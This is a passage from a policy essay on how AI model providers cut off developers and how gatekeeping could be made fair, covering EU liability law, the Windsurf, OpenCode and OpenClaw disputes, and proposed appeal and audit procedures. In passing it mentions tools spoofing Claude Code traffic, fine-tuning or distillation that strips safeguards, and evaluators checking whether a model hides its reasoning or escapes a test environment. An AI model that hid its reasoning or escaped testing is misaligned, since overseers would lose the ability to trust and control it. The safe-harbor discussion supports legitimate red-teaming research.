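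Hacker and Holweg argue against reading the recital as applying only to the original provider. They give the example of an organisation that tunes a powerful model on hate speech. The original provider did not do the tuning and may know nothing about it, so if the organisation isn't a provider either, nobody has a duty to assess the new danger. Hacker and Holweg concede that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

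In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission adopted the broader reading but set a high threshold. A modifier becomes a provider of the model if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose the original took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, which puts the threshold at 10^25. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the data. If the model has 100 billion parameters and the medicine company trains it on 600,000 tokens, the company uses about 6 × 10^11 × 600,000, or 3.6 × 10^17, operations. The threshold is almost 30 million times higher.

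Ordinary customers therefore fall well short of taking on the model provider's duties. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, since a small training job can badly damage a model's safeguards. The organisation with the hate-speech model would probably fall below the threshold too. Hacker and Holweg would combine a computing threshold with a structured check of what a modification could lead to. This would catch more of the dangerous changes, but a small company would find it harder to know in advance whether the duties applied to it than under a computing threshold alone, which it could check with a calculation.

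### Who pays for the damage

The AI Act's duties are separate from liability for a patient's injury. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

Hacker and Holweg argue that substantially modifying a general-purpose model makes a company its manufacturer under the directive, so the company may have to pay for the model's defects. They would use the same test of "substantial" in both laws, so that a company becomes a provider and a manufacturer at the same time.

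This doesn't necessarily free the original provider of liability. The directive shifts responsibility to a modifier when the change was outside the original manufacturer's control, and a change the manufacturer authorised counts as within its control. A provider that sells fine-tuning, does the training on its own machines and approves the result would struggle to argue that the change was outside its control. If both companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and will probably choose the one with more money.

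A provider that can be held liable for its customers' fine-tuned models has good reason to restrict fine-tuning. It could offer it only to businesses it has investigated, offer it only on weaker models, or require customers to cover its losses if someone sues. The last option gives the provider little protection if the customer is a small company that a single injury claim would bankrupt. Placing all the liability on the customer would make providers more willing to allow changes, but it would also give them less reason to test the changed models, and the small company would still be unable to pay the claim.

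Dividing the responsibility fairly requires knowing where the fault came from. Hacker and Holweg point out that if someone has kept a copy of the base model, investigators can give it the same prompts as the tuned version. If only the tuned version recommends the dangerous dose, the fault probably lies in the customer's data. If both do, the customer has a good defence. Under the directive, people can bring claims for up to ten years after a product reaches the market, and longer for some injuries that are slow to appear. Providers would therefore need to keep copies of models long after they stop serving them.

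## Do model providers cut off developers for safety or for business?

OpenAI suspended FoloToy because its teddy bear had put children at risk. In the other main disputes of 2025 and 2026, providers mostly cited capacity, cost or competition when they cut developers off. Nearly all of these disputes involved coding tools, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also sell.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

Windsurf makes a code editor with an AI assistant that lets customers choose among several companies' models. In early June 2025, Anthropic gave it less than a week's notice that it would lose nearly all of its direct access to the Claude 3.x models. Windsurf replied that it had been "continuously willing to pay for the capacity", according to the *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) from Cognition, which has since bought Windsurf. Windsurf could get some access to the same models through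 other hosts, but not enough in time. It stopped offering them to free users, except those who supplied their own Anthropic API key, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an alternative.

Anthropic's explanation changed within days. The American Bazaar reported that a spokesperson first said the company was saving capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Then Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the main reason was reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Kaplan thought it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also cited limited computing power as a lesser reason. Neither explanation involved Windsurf breaking a rule or endangering anyone.

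The two reasons are compatible, since a company short of computing power has to turn some customers away and may well start with a rival's future subsidiary. But of the two, only the reported sale explains why Anthropic picked Windsurf. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that nobody had confirmed the sale, so Windsurf lost access because of a possible sale.

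The deal collapsed, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and Cognition bought the rest of the company in mid-July. By 16 July, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. The timing fits Kaplan's explanation, though Anthropic was also adding capacity that summer.

### OpenCode and the cheaper way to buy Claude

Anthropic charges API customers for each token they use, while Claude subscribers pay a flat monthly fee of up to $200 for a usage allowance. The subscription is much cheaper for heavy users. One commenter quoted by VentureBeat estimated that a month's work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, could easily cost more than $1,000 through the API.

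OpenCode, an open-source rival to Claude Code, let people use their Claude subscriptions instead of the API. Users logged in with a Claude account and received a token that let OpenCode act for them. OpenCode then sent requests with that token, labelled as if they came from Claude Code. Around 9 January 2026, Anthropic's servers began rejecting these requests.

Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said tools imitating it broke Anthropic's terms of service. He objected on the technical grounds that they produced unusual traffic and didn't send the usage data that Claude Code sends, so Anthropic had trouble diagnosing faults and helping users (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Anthropic's abuse filters had also banned some subscribers by mistake. By 10 January, Shihipar said Anthropic had lifted all the bans it knew of, but the block on the tools stayed. OpenCode could still use Claude through the API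 at full price.

One developer asked why Anthropic would care which tool subscribers use, since the usage limits are the same for every tool. Anthropic likely cares because a flat fee works only if most people don't use their full allowance. A person typing into Claude Code stops to read, eat and sleep, but an automated agent can work all night.

12 Grams of Carbon's *Anthropic Did Not Make a Mistake in Cutting Off Third-party Clients* defends the block, noting that one tool's code included a file called "anthropic_spoof.txt". It is more sympathetic to users, most of whom probably didn't know their tool was breaking the rules. Investor Garry Tan's *Anthropic's War on Its Own Power Users* blames Anthropic's business model and says the company should sell access in the form developers want.

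Anthropic enforced the rule before stating it more clearly in writing. In February it updated its documentation to forbid using subscription passes in "any other product, tool, or service", then said after an outcry that nothing had changed, according to Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*. In March it sent OpenCode legal demands, according to the timeline in *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* (2026), and OpenCode removed its built-in support for Claude logins.

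### OpenClaw and the price of staying

OpenClaw, an open-source agent created by Peter Steinberger, can browse the web, answer messages and run code for hours without supervision. On 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting Claude subscriptions cover OpenClaw use. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) estimates that one copy running for a full day can use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of Claude at API prices. Those prices presumably include a profit margin, so Anthropic's own costs would have been lower, but a $200 subscription would hardly have covered them.

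This time Anthropic's main reason was capacity. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". He also complained about how OpenClaw arranged its requests. An agent on a long task sends much the same text repeatedly, and Claude Code arranges its requests so that Anthropic's servers can reuse earlier processing. OpenClaw often didn't, so the same task could cost Anthropic more (VentureBeat, 2026).

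A narrower rule might have required outside tools to reuse processing as efficiently as Claude Code does. Cherny contributed improvements to OpenClaw that helped with this, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026). But an efficient agent that runs nonstop could still cost more to run than its owner pays for a subscription.

OpenClaw's users could keep using Claude if they paid by the token. Anthropic gave subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's fee, along with discounts and refunds, but some users reported that their costs rose 10- to 50-fold. Steinberger complained that Anthropic had copied OpenClaw's popular features into its own product and then locked out open source. Anthropic had already blocked OpenCode in January, so the policy can't have been a response to Steinberger joining OpenAI in February, though the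 timing looked suspicious.

Anthropic has changed its terms several times since. In May it announced that from 15 June subscriptions would include a separate credit for outside tools and automated use, worth $20 to $200 a month at API prices. One developer, Theo Browne, calculated that users of some tools would get 25 times less for their money. Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) said that use through third-party apps still counted against subscription limits.

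Yet Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), published three weeks later, reproduces a warning from another coding agent, Pi, that such use costs extra. Both accounts could be right if the notice covered only apps built with Anthropic's developer kit, but few subscribers would have guessed that it was limited in this way.

In October Anthropic added monthly API credits to some subscriptions. Its *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* sets them at $100 or $200 for individuals on the Max plan and up to $500 for a team. Subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan get none.

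By November, Anthropic's rules barred outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own apps or sending users' requests through those users' subscriptions. Anthropic may enforce this "without prior notice". A company can, however, run an unmodified copy of Claude Code on its platform and let subscribers sign in to it. This exception is consistent with Anthropic's technical reasons, since Claude Code would still send usage data and reuse processing, but it also keeps subscribers inside Anthropic's product.

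### Google suspends its own subscribers

Antigravity is Google's coding platform. Some subscribers, including people paying $250 a month, connected OpenClaw to it so they could get more use out of Google's Gemini models. In mid-February 2026, Google began suspending them for violating its terms of service. Many received no warning, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

Varun Mohan, who had run Windsurf when Anthropic cut it off, now ran Google's Antigravity. VentureBeat reported that he blamed "malicious usage" for badly slowing the service for everyone else. He accepted that some of the users hadn't known about the rule, and promised them a way to regain access. The problem he described was heavy use in a way that Google had not intended, although "malicious" suggests an attack.

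Steinberger called the bans "draconian" and said that even Anthropic contacted him when there was a problem, according to Business Today (2026). Anthropic cut off OpenClaw's subscribers six weeks later. *Mass 403 ToS Bans on Gemini API/Antigravity for Open Source CLI Users* (2026), a subscriber's post on Google's forum, complained that Google had never listed which tools were allowed and that paid credits were now unusable. Some users said they had lost their entire Google accounts, but Google said it had cut off only Antigravity.

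Google then relented, and a reply in the forum thread *Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity* announced an automated unban for all affected accounts. Another post, *Appeal*, came from a subscriber who had assumed that OpenClaw was the problem, admitted to using it, and got access back in three days. But Google later suspended the account again, and the subscriber then blamed an add-on that sent automatic messages to reset the usage allowance early. This kind of mistake would have been less likely if Google had told users what triggered their bans.

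### What the reasons have in common

The table shows who offered each explanation. "Others" means critics, users or journalists.

| Reason | Windsurf | OpenCode | OpenClaw on Claude | OpenClaw on Antigravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical stability | | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Missing usage data | | Provider | | |
| Computing capacity or cost | Provider | Others | Provider | Provider |
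| Competition | Provider | Others | Others | Others |
| Danger to users or the public | | | | |

The bottom row is empty even though a safety argument was available. OpenClaw can run commands and read files on its owner's computer, so a mistake or a malicious instruction could do serious damage. But Anthropic kept serving OpenClaw to anyone who paid API prices, which it is unlikely to have done if it had thought the tool too dangerous to supply. Apple's willingness to relax its rules on payment links in return for a 27 percent fee similarly suggested a commercial motive.

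Missing usage data can't fully explain the block on OpenCode either, because OpenCode sends no more of it when users pay by the token. The difference is that those users bear the cost of a badly written tool themselves.

Charging more is an ordinary response to a shortage, and it isn't dishonest. Whether a provider will accept more money also helps show if it cut off a developer because of cost or competition. OpenCode's and OpenClaw's users could get Claude back by paying more, which suggests that cost was the main problem. Competition seems a more likely reason in Windsurf's case, because it offered to pay and was refused.

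### Commercial rules for ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI also applies commercial rules to the plugins it reviews for ChatGPT's directory. The table compares four of these rules, from OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* and its review requirements, with Apple's nearest equivalents.

| OpenAI's rule for plugins | Apple's nearest equivalent |
|---|---|
| A plugin may sell physical goods but not digital ones, such as subscriptions or credits | An app may sell digital goods, but generally through Apple's payment system |
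| A plugin may not link to a page for buying or upgrading a subscription | Apple banned links to outside payment pages until an American court made it allow them |
| A plugin should do something the product can't already do | An app must be useful, and new apps in crowded categories must be meaningfully different |
| OpenAI may remove a plugin "at any time and for any reason without notice" | Apple may reject an app "for any reason", and may remove one without cause if it gives notice |

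OpenAI's ban on digital sales is stricter than Apple's rule, but there is a reasonable case for it while the directory is new. Subscriptions are easy to start and often hard to cancel, and plugins have to be suitable for users as young as 13. OpenAI also earns no commission by blocking a sale, whereas Apple profits when a sale moves to its own payment system. But the ban covers honest sellers too, and it makes a plugin less valuable to companies that depend on subscriptions, some of which compete with OpenAI. OpenAI could instead allow verified sellers to offer subscriptions with clear prices and an easy way to cancel.

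The ban on checkout links is harder to defend as protection against fraud. Plugins that sell physical goods generally have to send buyers to the seller's website to pay, so OpenAI evidently accepts the risk of outside payment pages. A fake shoe shop could steal card details as easily as a fake music service. The rule makes more sense as a way to enforce the ban on digital sales, or to stop a chatbot from pestering people to upgrade. A plugin may still explain that a feature needs a different plan and link to a page describing the options.

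Requiring plugins to do something new keeps out clutter, and ChatGPT might have trouble choosing between a plugin and a built-in feature that does the same thing. But OpenAI decides what ChatGPT can do, and the guidelines apply to published plugins as well as new ones. If OpenAI added medicine reminders to ChatGPT, a medicine company's reminder plugin could be removed even though it hadn't changed. Apple caused a similar dispute in 2008 when it rejected the app Podcaster for duplicating part of iTunes. OpenAI could avoid much of the problem by letting existing plugins stay when it adds a competing feature.

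A provider that finds a plugin stealing data should be able to remove it without notice. OpenAI's clause gives legal concerns, security and policy violations as examples of reasons for doing so, but because these are only examples, the clause would also cover removing a plugin that competed with a new OpenAI product. A narrower clause could allow immediate removal for urgent dangers and require notice for everything else.

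### Terms against competing models

Model providers also restrict what customers can build with a model's answers. Anthropic's commercial terms, as VentureBeat quotes them, forbid customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". They also forbid reverse engineering. OpenAI's and Google's terms have included similar restrictions on developing competing models.

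The providers' main concern is distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate the answers of another. At $15 per million tokens, the price The Next Web gives for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $30,000. Training on them wouldn't reproduce the whole model, but it could pass on skills that Anthropic had spent far more to develop. If developers were free to do this, companies would have less reason to pay for the original research.

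Providers also have a security argument against copying. Whoever trains the copy chooses which of the original model's answers to train it on, and can leave out every refusal. The copy may have some of the original's abilities without its safeguards, and the original provider can't monitor or withdraw it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using large numbers of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and warned that the copies might lack Claude's safeguards.

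Critics see these terms as a way to keep out competition. Anthropic's clause covers any competing "product or service", not just models, and Anthropic keeps entering new markets. A customer can become a competitor without doing anything new, as Cursor did when Anthropic launched Claude Code. The providers also want a protection that many writers and artists say they never had when AI companies trained models on their work.

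In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI had reportedly been using Claude to benchmark its own models and to test how Claude responded to safety prompts, which Anthropic considered a breach of its terms. In January 2026 staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found that Claude no longer worked for them in Cursor. An xAI co-founder told them that, according to Cursor, the block was a policy Anthropic was now enforcing against all its major competitors.

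The security argument is weak in both cases. Comparing models does not copy them, and tests of safety behaviour can help everyone. xAI's staff had reportedly been using Claude to speed up their own development work, as any software company might. A company is normally free to refuse to help its rivals, but that is a commercial reason for cutting them off, not a security one. Concerns about copying and security support a narrower rule against training models on the answers of another company's model, with an exception for safety tests.

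Even that rule may be hard to enforce in court. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects either model weights or the text that models produce. A provider can still close the account of a customer it suspects, if it can identify the customer.

### How easily can developers switch?

One reply to complaints about these cutoffs is that developers can go elsewhere, as OpenCode did. By 10 January, about a day after the block, it had released a version that worked with ChatGPT subscriptions, with OpenAI's support. OpenAI later made similar arrangements with other tools. These arrangements won it customers from its rival, which is how competition should work.

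OpenCode was unusually well placed to switch providers because it was built to work with many companies' models, but it also needed a rival provider willing to accept it. Google suspended people for much the same conduct the following month, so OpenAI was the exception among the three big American providers. Whether OpenAI can keep accepting such heavy use at a flat price is uncertain, and Steinberger, when asked about this, said, "We're working on it."

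Customers can be worse off even when a substitute exists. The Decoder wrote in April that Claude probably handled most of OpenClaw's traffic, because Anthropic then had the strongest models and Steinberger had built OpenClaw around them. Windsurf could offer Gemini at a discount, but several developers were frustrated at losing direct access to the models they preferred.

A model's performance depends partly on the software around it, so changing models can produce unexpected results. In July 2026 a developer noticed that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better on some tasks inside Claude Code than inside OpenAI's own Codex, according to 冬梅 (2026), in *AI圈上演神级互撕！Codex、Claude Code两位负责人公开对喷*. The head of Codex then published instructions for combining the two. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* reports that other developers ran different models in Claude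 Code to save money. In August Anthropic suspended the account of Alex Getman, a developer who had built such a combination, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the combination was the reason.

Switching is much harder for a company that has fine-tuned a hosted model, because it has to train a replacement elsewhere and find out whether the new model makes different mistakes. For the medicine company, that could mean weeks of checking doses, and Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice. The company could keep a second tuned model ready elsewhere, but it would be paying for a model it might never use.

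A developer who needs an ability that only one provider offers can't switch providers. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, a security team that lost access could not have bought an equally good model elsewhere. Competitors may catch up within months, but a team with a serious flaw to repair may not be able to wait that long.

When developers can easily switch model providers, a provider has less power to punish a competitor, but bans that protect people are also less effective. FoloToy resumed sales of its bear about a week after pausing them, although OpenAI said it had not restored the company's access.

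## What procedures would keep gatekeeping fair?

Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice, and Google gave many of the subscribers it suspended none at all. EU law already requires more of online platforms. A platform that removes a business's products or closes its account has to explain why, and usually has to consider the business's complaint. These rules mostly don't cover model providers, but they have applied to Apple long enough to show how such rights work in practice.

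### Reasons, notice and complaints in EU law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), usually called the platform-to-business regulation, covers the App Store and protects businesses that reach consumers through a platform. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, which also covers the App Store, protects anyone whose content or account a platform restricts, including businesses.

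| Duty | Platform-to-business regulation | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Specific facts and the rule relied on, by the time a restriction takes effect | Much the same, if the platform alleges illegal content or a breach of its terms |
| Notice | 30 days before ending the whole service | No general notice period |
| Internal complaints | Free, and handled within a reasonable time | Free, open for at least six months, and not decided by software alone |
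| Outside settlement | Mediation, which either side can walk away from | A certified body, whose decision does not bind the platform |

Suppose the medicine reminder company is based in Lisbon and Apple objects to one of its apps. Apple can remove the app at once, but it must send the company "a statement of reasons for that decision on a durable medium", such as an email, according to the rule quoted in Better Regulation's *Article 4 Restriction, suspension and termination*. To close the company's whole account, Apple must give its reasons 30 days ahead. The company can use that time to fix the fault, complain or warn its customers.

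A platform can skip the 30 days if another law requires it to act sooner, or if it can show that the business has repeatedly broken its terms. In the second case it doesn't have to give reasons either. The second exception is wide because the platform is the first to judge whether a business has broken the terms.

Under the DSA, a developer can take a dispute with a platform to an outside body certified by a national regulator. The platform pays the fees if the developer wins. The platform must take part in good faith, but the result isn't binding.

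### The proposed repeal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the platform-to-business regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus*, the Commission's reason was that the DSA and the Digital Markets Act had superseded the regulation.

Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands disagreed in their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*. They pointed out that the DSA's complaint system covers only disputes about illegal content or alleged breaches of a platform's terms, so a developer harmed by a technical fault on the platform would have nowhere to complain. The Commission had proposed to keep the articles on reasons, notice and complaints until the end of 2032, but the four governments wanted them to be permanent.

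Member states moved toward that view. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, replaces the repeal with a list of articles to delete. It would remove the rules on mediation but keep those on reasons, notice and complaints. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from June, adds a review of the remaining articles every three years.

None of this is law yet, so the 2019 regulation remains in force. The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament settles its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). KIberblick expects Parliament to do so in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

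### Forty-eight complaints in a year

The regulation requires platforms to publish figures on the complaints they receive. The table comes from Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*.

| Year to July | Complaints | Apple upheld its decision | Apple reversed it | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 11.25 |
| 2022 | 64 | 60 | 4 | 4.83 |
| 2023 | 45 | 39 | 6 | 4.18 |
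| 2024 | 42 | 37 | 5 | 4.33 |
| 2025 | 48 | 43 | 5 | 3.96 |

Developers won about 10 percent of these complaints, both in the latest year and over all five years. That is higher than the 1.6 to 4.9 percent success rate for Apple's ordinary appeals in 2025, though developers who use a specialised EU procedure may have stronger cases or better lawyers.

A reversal usually didn't mean that Apple had made a mistake. In 17 of the 22 reversals, the developer had fixed a problem, promised improvements, settled a dispute with another company or supplied new information. In the other five, an investigation found evidence in the developer's favour.

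Warning developers before expelling them seems to have helped. Four of the five reversals in the latest year concerned developers whom Apple had marked for termination but not yet expelled, and these developers kept their accounts. But Apple had already taken down some of their apps, so they may have lost sales while they waited.

Forty-eight complaints is very few compared with the 193,035 accounts Apple terminated worldwide in 2025, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because only businesses established in the EU that sell to consumers there can use the complaint procedure. Apple also attributed nearly all the terminations to fraud, and scammers have little reason to ask for another review.

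Honest developers may also have taken an easier route, by appealing to Apple in the ordinary way or petitioning its App Review Board to restore an account. Those who succeeded didn't need the EU procedure. Others may never have heard of it. The four governments describe a "growing awareness" of these rights and a rising number of complaints about platforms that ignore them, which suggests that awareness used to be low. Some developers may have expected to lose because Apple would be judging its own decision.

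The low number of complaints is harmless if the ordinary appeals give honest developers what they need. But if those developers have given up, the procedure is failing the people it was meant for. Apple could help settle which explanation is right by publishing how many EU businesses received a decision they could have challenged. A regulator could then ask a sample of those that didn't complain why.

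### Do these laws reach model providers?

The platform-to-business regulation covers "online intermediation services". These are online services that have contracts with businesses and let them offer goods or services to consumers, with the aim of starting direct transactions between the two. legalblog.ie's *Online Intermediation [EU]* describes them more simply as services that connect EU businesses with EU consumers.

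A model API almost certainly fails that test. Patients find the medicine company through its own app, and the model provider supplies the answers but doesn't bring in customers. The DSA's complaint rules don't cover an API either, because they apply to services that store information for users and spread it to the public, whereas an API returns each answer to the customer who asked for it. Neither act would therefore have given FoloToy or Windsurf a right to notice, even if they had been European companies.

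A fine-tuning service doesn't introduce businesses to consumers either, but the DSA may still entitle its customers to an explanation for some decisions. The duty to give reasons applies to any service that stores information at a customer's request, even privately, and a provider that keeps a customer's training file arguably does that. If the provider closed the account because the file broke its terms, the customer could demand an explanation. The duty applies less clearly when a model fails a safety test, because the provider is withholding a new model rather than removing something the customer stored. The customer would also have no right to an internal complaint, because the training file was never public.

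A plugin directory is much closer to an app store. A grocer's plugin in ChatGPT offers food to consumers, and under the regulation it doesn't matter that they pay on the grocer's own site. Both laws probably apply to sellers in the EU with customers there. OpenAI would then have trouble relying on its clause about removing plugins without notice. It could remove a single plugin immediately but would have to give reasons, and it would usually need to wait 30 days before ending a seller's access altogether. It is less clear whether the laws cover a plugin that sells nothing and only answers questions.

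Sites that host models for download are harder to classify. Hugging Face publishes what its users upload, much as a social network does. But Gorwa and Veale found that model marketplaces "fall through the cracks" of the main laws on platforms and on AI, and were regulating themselves without clear guidance.

### Published rules and numbers

According to Gorwa and Veale, Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case when it blocked the model trained on 4chan posts. The company's chief executive had first suggested keeping the model online with more warnings and without the tools that made it easy to run. Blocking it may well have been right, but the model's creator had no rule to check beforehand.

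Model providers now publish usage rules, but Klyman found that they rarely disclose how they enforce those rules. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues launched at Stanford in 2023, scores developers on whether they explain how they enforce their usage policies, give reasons for enforcement actions to the users affected, and offer an appeal.

Anthropic has adopted part of this by publishing totals for banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. But these totals combine people who chat with Claude and companies that build on it, so they don't show how often Anthropic wrongly cuts off a developer. OpenAI publishes case studies of malicious accounts it has closed, which help readers understand attackers but not OpenAI's mistakes. Neither company appears to publish a breakdown by rule like Apple's. It would be especially useful to know what share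 of banned developers have products that compete with the provider's own.

### Protection for safety researchers

People who test a model's safeguards have to ask it for things its provider forbids, so they may look like attackers to an automated monitor. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, a provider could let universities or other trusted bodies vet applicants.

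There has been more progress on the first promise. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits companies that sign its safety chapter not to take legal action against outside evaluators who test models within set limits. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Anthropic and OpenAI have also paid invited outsiders to look for ways around their safeguards.

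No large provider appears to have promised all good-faith researchers that it won't ban them, and that promise may matter more than legal protection. The US Register of Copyrights recognised that researchers can lose their accounts even when the law permits their work. A ban is also an easy way for a provider to get rid of a critic, even if its software flagged the account for reasons unrelated to the criticism.

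### Review by someone else

The Santa Clara Principles, which civil society organisations and academics wrote for social media companies in 2018, call for someone who wasn't involved in the original decision to review every appeal. This is a modest demand, since the reviewer can still work for the same company. Apple and Google are among the companies that have endorsed the principles.

Meta created an outside panel, the Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020. The board can overturn Meta's decisions on individual posts, and Meta has agreed to comply. Longpre and colleagues wanted an independent appeal for suspended researchers. No large model provider appears to have set up a comparable panel for researchers or businesses.

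An outside panel would need different skills from Meta's. To judge whether Google was right to suspend someone over OpenClaw, it would have to read server logs and understand how the tool uses a subscription. It would also need the authority to find that a provider acted for commercial reasons. If it could rule only on whether a developer had broken the terms, it would side with the provider in most of the coding-tool disputes, because the terms were written to allow the cutoff.

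### Keeping safety staff away from prices

In the OpenClaw dispute, the head of Claude Code, which competes with OpenClaw, publicly explained Anthropic's decision, and the head of Antigravity explained Google's. Both men knew the technical problem well, but they also had their own products to defend.

Other industries separate these roles. After credit rating agencies gave high marks to mortgage investments that later collapsed, the US Securities and Exchange Commission barred analysts who help decide a rating from negotiating its fee. It later kept sales staff out of rating decisions. The Digital Markets Act requires designated gatekeepers such as Apple to have a compliance team independent of their operating businesses.

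A model provider could follow the same pattern. Its safety team would decide whether a developer was dangerous, without seeing what the developer paid or which of the provider's products it competed with. The commercial team could still refuse a customer, but it would have to give a commercial reason. OpenAI has a board committee that can delay releases on safety grounds, but this power applies only to models. No provider appears to have announced that it separates safety decisions from commercial ones when it bans customers.

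The separation can't be complete, because a safety team has to know what a product does and will often recognise a rival from that alone. Its members also own shares in the company and ultimately report to the same chief executive, who can overrule them as Tim Cook overruled Phil Schiller on payment links. A separate team would at least leave a record of such disagreements.

### Objections to more procedure

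Detailed reasons can help bad actors evade detection. If a provider tells a scammer which phrase triggered its monitor, the scammer will use another phrase. The DSA partly allows for this, since platforms need not give reasons to people who post deceptive commercial material in bulk. But a provider can usually name the rule and the product concerned without revealing how it found the breach. If the evidence is sensitive, the provider could show it to an independent reviewer who has agreed to keep it confidential. The developer would still have to argue without seeing all the evidence, but someone outside the company would have checked the facts.

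Thirty days' notice can be dangerous, as it would have been for a teddy bear that was telling children how to light matches. In an emergency, it would be better for the provider to suspend access immediately, tell the developer that day what harm it fears, and have someone who wasn't involved in the decision review it within perhaps five working days. Access would then return unless the reviewer upheld the suspension or needed more time. Apple's average of four days suggests that this is feasible, at least for small numbers of complaints.

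Under such a rule, OpenAI could have suspended FoloToy's bear on the day it read PIRG's report, but Anthropic would have had to give Windsurf ordinary notice because it cited no danger. A provider might call every dispute an emergency, so it should also have to publish how many emergency suspensions its reviewers overturn.

The last objection is cost. Apple received 10,127 appeals against terminations in 2025. If outside reviewers spent two hours on each, the work would take about 20,000 hours, or a year for 11 full-time staff. Apple already employs more than 500 app reviewers, so it could easily afford this, but a start-up with 20 staff could not. EU law exempts small companies from most of these complaint procedures. A large model provider may also ban far more accounts than Apple does, many of them created by software. It could reserve outside review for developers with paying customers,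 because those developers have the most to lose.

### Public licensing and audit

A government could license developers itself instead of leaving the decision to companies. The strongest argument for this is that developers could hold an agency accountable for its errors. Apple's licence agreement leaves a wrongly rejected developer with almost no legal recourse. A public agency generally has to give reasons, and a developer can ask a court to overturn its decision. After Apple removed ICEBlock, Joshua Aaron had to argue that officials had coerced a private company. If an agency had revoked a licence, Aaron could have challenged the revocation directly.

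The developer might still get no money, because the US government is immune from most claims over decisions that the law leaves to an official's judgement. Agencies tend to be cautious, because the public blames them far more for approving a dangerous product than for delaying a useful one. Licensing is also slower than app review. Apple finishes most app reviews within a day, while the US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on most moderate-risk medical devices, which include some software, within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company.

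Licensing everyone who builds on a model would involve enormous numbers of small businesses. According to Ansari, Williams and colleagues favour starting with voluntary guidance and with duties on the original model providers before regulating downstream developers directly.

Governments could also write the rules and leave companies to carry them out. Ansari cites a proposal by Heim and colleagues for cloud companies to secure systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules. Banks already do something similar to prevent money laundering, but a bank that fears a fine may close an account on weak suspicion, and American law forbids it from telling the customer that it has reported a suspicious transaction. A legal duty like this can therefore lead to more false rejections and fewer explanations, unless the law also gives customers a way to appeal.

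An audit leaves decisions with the company but lets outsiders check how it makes them. Under the DSA, the largest platforms, including the App Store, must pay for a yearly independent audit that covers their duties to give reasons and handle complaints. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, which is an obvious weakness. An audit can't restore anyone's account, but it can reveal a pattern that no single developer could see, such as a rule that a company enforces mainly against its competitors.

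### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders already work inside two of the largest model providers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

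These evaluators examine models and their risks, and might discover that a model hides its reasoning or can escape a test environment. Neither company has asked them to check whether a banned developer had broken a rule, or whether safety was the real reason for a cutoff. The comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's power, because bank examiners work for a government that can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR can only publish what it finds.

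The arrangement could still be extended to decisions about developers. People who can already read a company's internal documents could compare the reason it gave a developer with what its staff wrote at the time, much as Judge Gonzalez Rogers did with Apple's emails about payment links. They would need to be joined by experts in competition law, since experts in testing models may know little about it. They would also need access to files on individual customers, who might reasonably object to a third party reading them.
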